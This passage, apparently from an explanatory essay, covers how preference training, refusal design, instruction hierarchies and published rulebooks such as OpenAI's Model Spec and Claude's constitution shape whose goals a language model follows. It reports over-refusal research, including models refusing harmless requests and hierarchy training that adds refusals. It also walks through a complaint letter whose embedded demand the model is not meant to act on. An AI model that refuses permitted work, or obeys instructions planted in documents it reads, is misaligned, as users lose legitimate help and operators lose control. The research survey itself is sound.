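At the optimum, a reward gap of ln 3 multiplies the odds in favour of the neutral summary by 3^(1/β). With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, this is 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23. Training moves a policy towards this optimum but stops well before reaching it. A model that imitated the same labelers would keep "liar" about a quarter of the time, whereas a model trained for reward could almost always drop it.

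Labelers who disagree with the majority may have good reasons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group whose members see it differently from other labelers.

### Whose opinions tuned models express

Surveys offer a way to measure whose views a model's defaults resemble. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs about 1,500 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They compared the model's probabilities for the answers with the shares of people who chose them, using the score

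similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answers, arranged in order, and W is the average number of steps by which the model's probability would have to move to match the people's. Suppose a question has four answers, and people split evenly between the second and third. If the model puts all its probability on the second, half of it has to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.83.

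The models' answers differed from those of most demographic groups about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Models with only pretraining answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while those trained on human feedback had shifted towards the answers of liberal, wealthier and better-educated people. The most heavily trained of them, text-davinci-003, often gave nearly all its probability to one answer even where the public was divided, as expected from the calculation above.

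Labelers' influence could explain the shift, but the study can't isolate that influence because the models also differed in their prompts, guidelines and other training. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), researchers at Anthropic similarly compared their model's answers with those of people in different countries. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

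Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model writes in conversation. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models gave substantially different answers when they could reply freely, and that small changes in wording altered the results. The models in all three studies are now old, and developers have since tried to make political neutrality a default. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed political bias, by the company's own definition of bias.

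### Goals the model learns not to pursue

Designers can deliberately train a model to refuse an instruction instead of following it. Suppose the employee asks, "Summarize this complaint and find the owner's home address so I can frighten her into dropping it." In supervised training, a designer can pair such requests with answers that decline. In reinforcement learning, the designer can make the reward R(g, x, y) high for declining and low for complying. Either way, the model must still interpret the goal to identify what it should not do. The designer also decides whether the model should refuse the whole request or write the summary and decline the rest.

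InstructGPT had little training in refusing harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues let it follow them and call this perhaps its greatest limitation. They explain that the harm often depends on facts outside the prompt. For example, someone may want toxic text to train a filter that detects it. For a while, they asked labelers to mark potentially harmful replies, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the replies.

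Later designers still had to decide which requests a model should refuse, and they can make it refuse too many or too few. *XSTest* (2023) collects harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and some models of the time refused many of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* that further tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and that the effect depends partly on how the answers are formatted. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore unintentionally undo some of the original designer's decisions.

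### When instructions conflict

Companies that build products on a model usually add instructions that their users don't see. Suppose the council's software supplier has written "Summarize every letter in one neutral sentence", while the employee asks the model to keep the owner's words. The letter ends with "Tell the council to pay me in full." The model receives all of this as text and needs a way to decide which sentences set its goal.

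In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to rank developers' instructions above users', and users' above anything in documents or search results. To create examples with compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to follow all of them. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower one. This training made the model much more resistant to attacks, including kinds absent from training, but the model also refused some harmless requests.

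Later tests found that many models rank instructions unreliably. In *IHEval* (2025), the best open model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models favoured certain kinds of constraint wherever they appeared, so these preferences partly overrode the ranking. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) trains models on conflicts simple enough for a program to grade. Their simplicity helps to separate failures of ranking from failures of ability, because when a model can't do a task, its failure doesn't show which instruction it prioritised.

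The ranking is a policy decision, and the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets it out in detail. The table applies its levels to the complaint.

| Level | Who writes it | In the complaint example | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | No help with violence against the official | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | Special rules if the user is a teenager | OpenAI |
| Developer | The software supplier | "One neutral sentence" | OpenAI |
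| User | The council employee | "Keep the owner's own words" | OpenAI and the supplier |
| Guideline | OpenAI | The usual format of a summary | Anyone, even implicitly |
| No authority | The bakery owner | "Tell the council to pay me in full" | Not applicable |

Under these rules, the model should write one neutral sentence. It can mention the owner's demand for payment as part of her complaint, but it should not act on the demand.

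OpenAI also places some of its own defaults at the user level, where only an explicit request can override them. An explicit request or the context can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. By choosing the level for each default, OpenAI decides how easily a user can change it.

### What users may change under current rules

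OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

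Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance from the new version so that style can adapt to what people prefer. It kept a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. The council employee can ask for a summary from the owner's point of view, but the model should not slant a summary merely to please the employee.

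OpenAI also added rules for filling gaps from past conversations and stored memories. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. The model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically, for instance, should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. The conflicting dates in the complaint are a milder case, and a short note to the employee would probably be enough.

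Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company calls the final authority on its vision for Claude and gives a central role in training. Fortune (2026) describes how the model uses the principles to critique and revise its own replies. This reduces reliance on labelers' individual choices, but a model must interpret the written principles instead.

In the January 2026 version, businesses that build on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, can adjust or restrict its defaults within Anthropic's limits. Users can make further changes within what the operator allows. For the complaint, the result is much the same as under OpenAI's ranking. But Anthropic doesn't treat its ordering as strict, and it gives users some protections that operators can't remove. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help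 elsewhere.

The companies differ more in how they want the model to handle cases nobody wrote down. Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons, because a model may apply a fixed rule badly in situations the rule's author didn't foresee. It keeps a few absolute rules for the most serious cases, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, and accepts that rules can make behaviour more predictable and easier to test. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. It wants them to follow the ranked instructions instead. Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec has, if anything, widened the gap between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

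Both companies warn that their models may not always behave as their documents describe. A document can also leave hard cases unsettled. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of OpenAI's examples is that many have an obvious answer for several reasons, so they don't teach the model what to do when the principles really conflict. Designers still have to settle such cases through the training answers and rewards. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish documents of this kind, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

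### Do instructions put users in charge?

One view is that when goals are stated in plain language, users specify them rather than designers. A robot's user can choose only among the targets its designer provided, while a chatbot's user can ask for a summary in any length, tone or language. InstructGPT's results on toxic text support this view. The model was about as toxic as GPT-3 when given no instruction about tone, less toxic when told to be respectful, and much more toxic when told to be toxic.

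The opposing view is that designers decide much of the specification by setting defaults and limits. Most people won't list every preference, and they can't object to a choice they never notice. The council employee will see that a summary is too long, but may not realize that it repeats a wrong date. Designers also decide which defaults users can change and which requests the model refuses. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits Anthropic with openly stating that its own interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators.

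These views are compatible because they concern different choices. Users have real control over what they can see and describe, if the model follows instructions reliably. Designers keep more control over omissions, the handling of errors and the limits on requests. Publishing the defaults gives users slightly more control, because they can then learn what to ask for.

Designers can't avoid responsibility for these choices by having no defaults. OpenAI argued in 2025 that working out every such choice from general principles would be impractical and would make its models less predictable. Asking the user is also a default, and asking four questions before every summary would be a bad one. A model can also ask too little and guess at the user's deeper wishes. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

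### Conditioning on a group's preferences

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that designers could train models that users can condition on the preferences of particular groups. In goal-conditioning terms, the policy would become π(y | g, x, c), where c identifies the group, and the reward would also depend on c. If the labelers who preferred to keep "liar" in the complaint formed a recognizable group, the model could give them the version with "liar" and everyone else the neutral one. The calculation that turned a three-to-one majority into near certainty would then apply separately within each group.

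The simplest way to make a model reflect a group's opinions is to name the group in the prompt. When Santurkar and colleagues asked models to answer as a member of a given group would, the answers usually moved somewhat closer to the group's real ones. Large differences remained, and models that had represented some groups worse than others still did so. In Anthropic's study of global opinions, naming a country also moved the answers towards those of its people, but some of the results reflected harmful stereotypes. Asking the question in a country's main language did not reliably make the answers more like those of its speakers.

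In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) added a small network that learned from many groups how to predict a group's preferences from a few of its answers. For groups absent from training, it predicted preferences more accurately than prompting or ordinary fine-tuning did. However, the experiments used survey questions with fixed answers, and predicting which answer most members of a group favour is much easier than writing a summary they would consider fair.

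Members of a group also disagree with each other, so conditioning on the group can reproduce the original problem on a smaller scale. If bakery owners split three to one over the word "liar", a model trained to maximize their average preference would again nearly always side with the majority. Dividing people into smaller and smaller groups would eventually mean learning each person's preferences separately, and the model would be least accurate for people who supply little data.

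Someone must also choose the group c. If the model infers it from a user's background, it may give people the opinions it predicts they want, which conflicts with OpenAI's current rule on objectivity. Letting users name the group avoids this, but a summary for one group can still harm another. For example, if the council asked for a version that suited its officials, that version could harm the owner. Ouyang and colleagues point out that no system can match everyone's preferences at once.

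Some designers have instead asked the public to help write one set of rules for everyone. In OpenAI's pilot studies, around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules, but OpenAI conceded that the results did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The researchers still selected the participants, merged their statements and turned them into training data.
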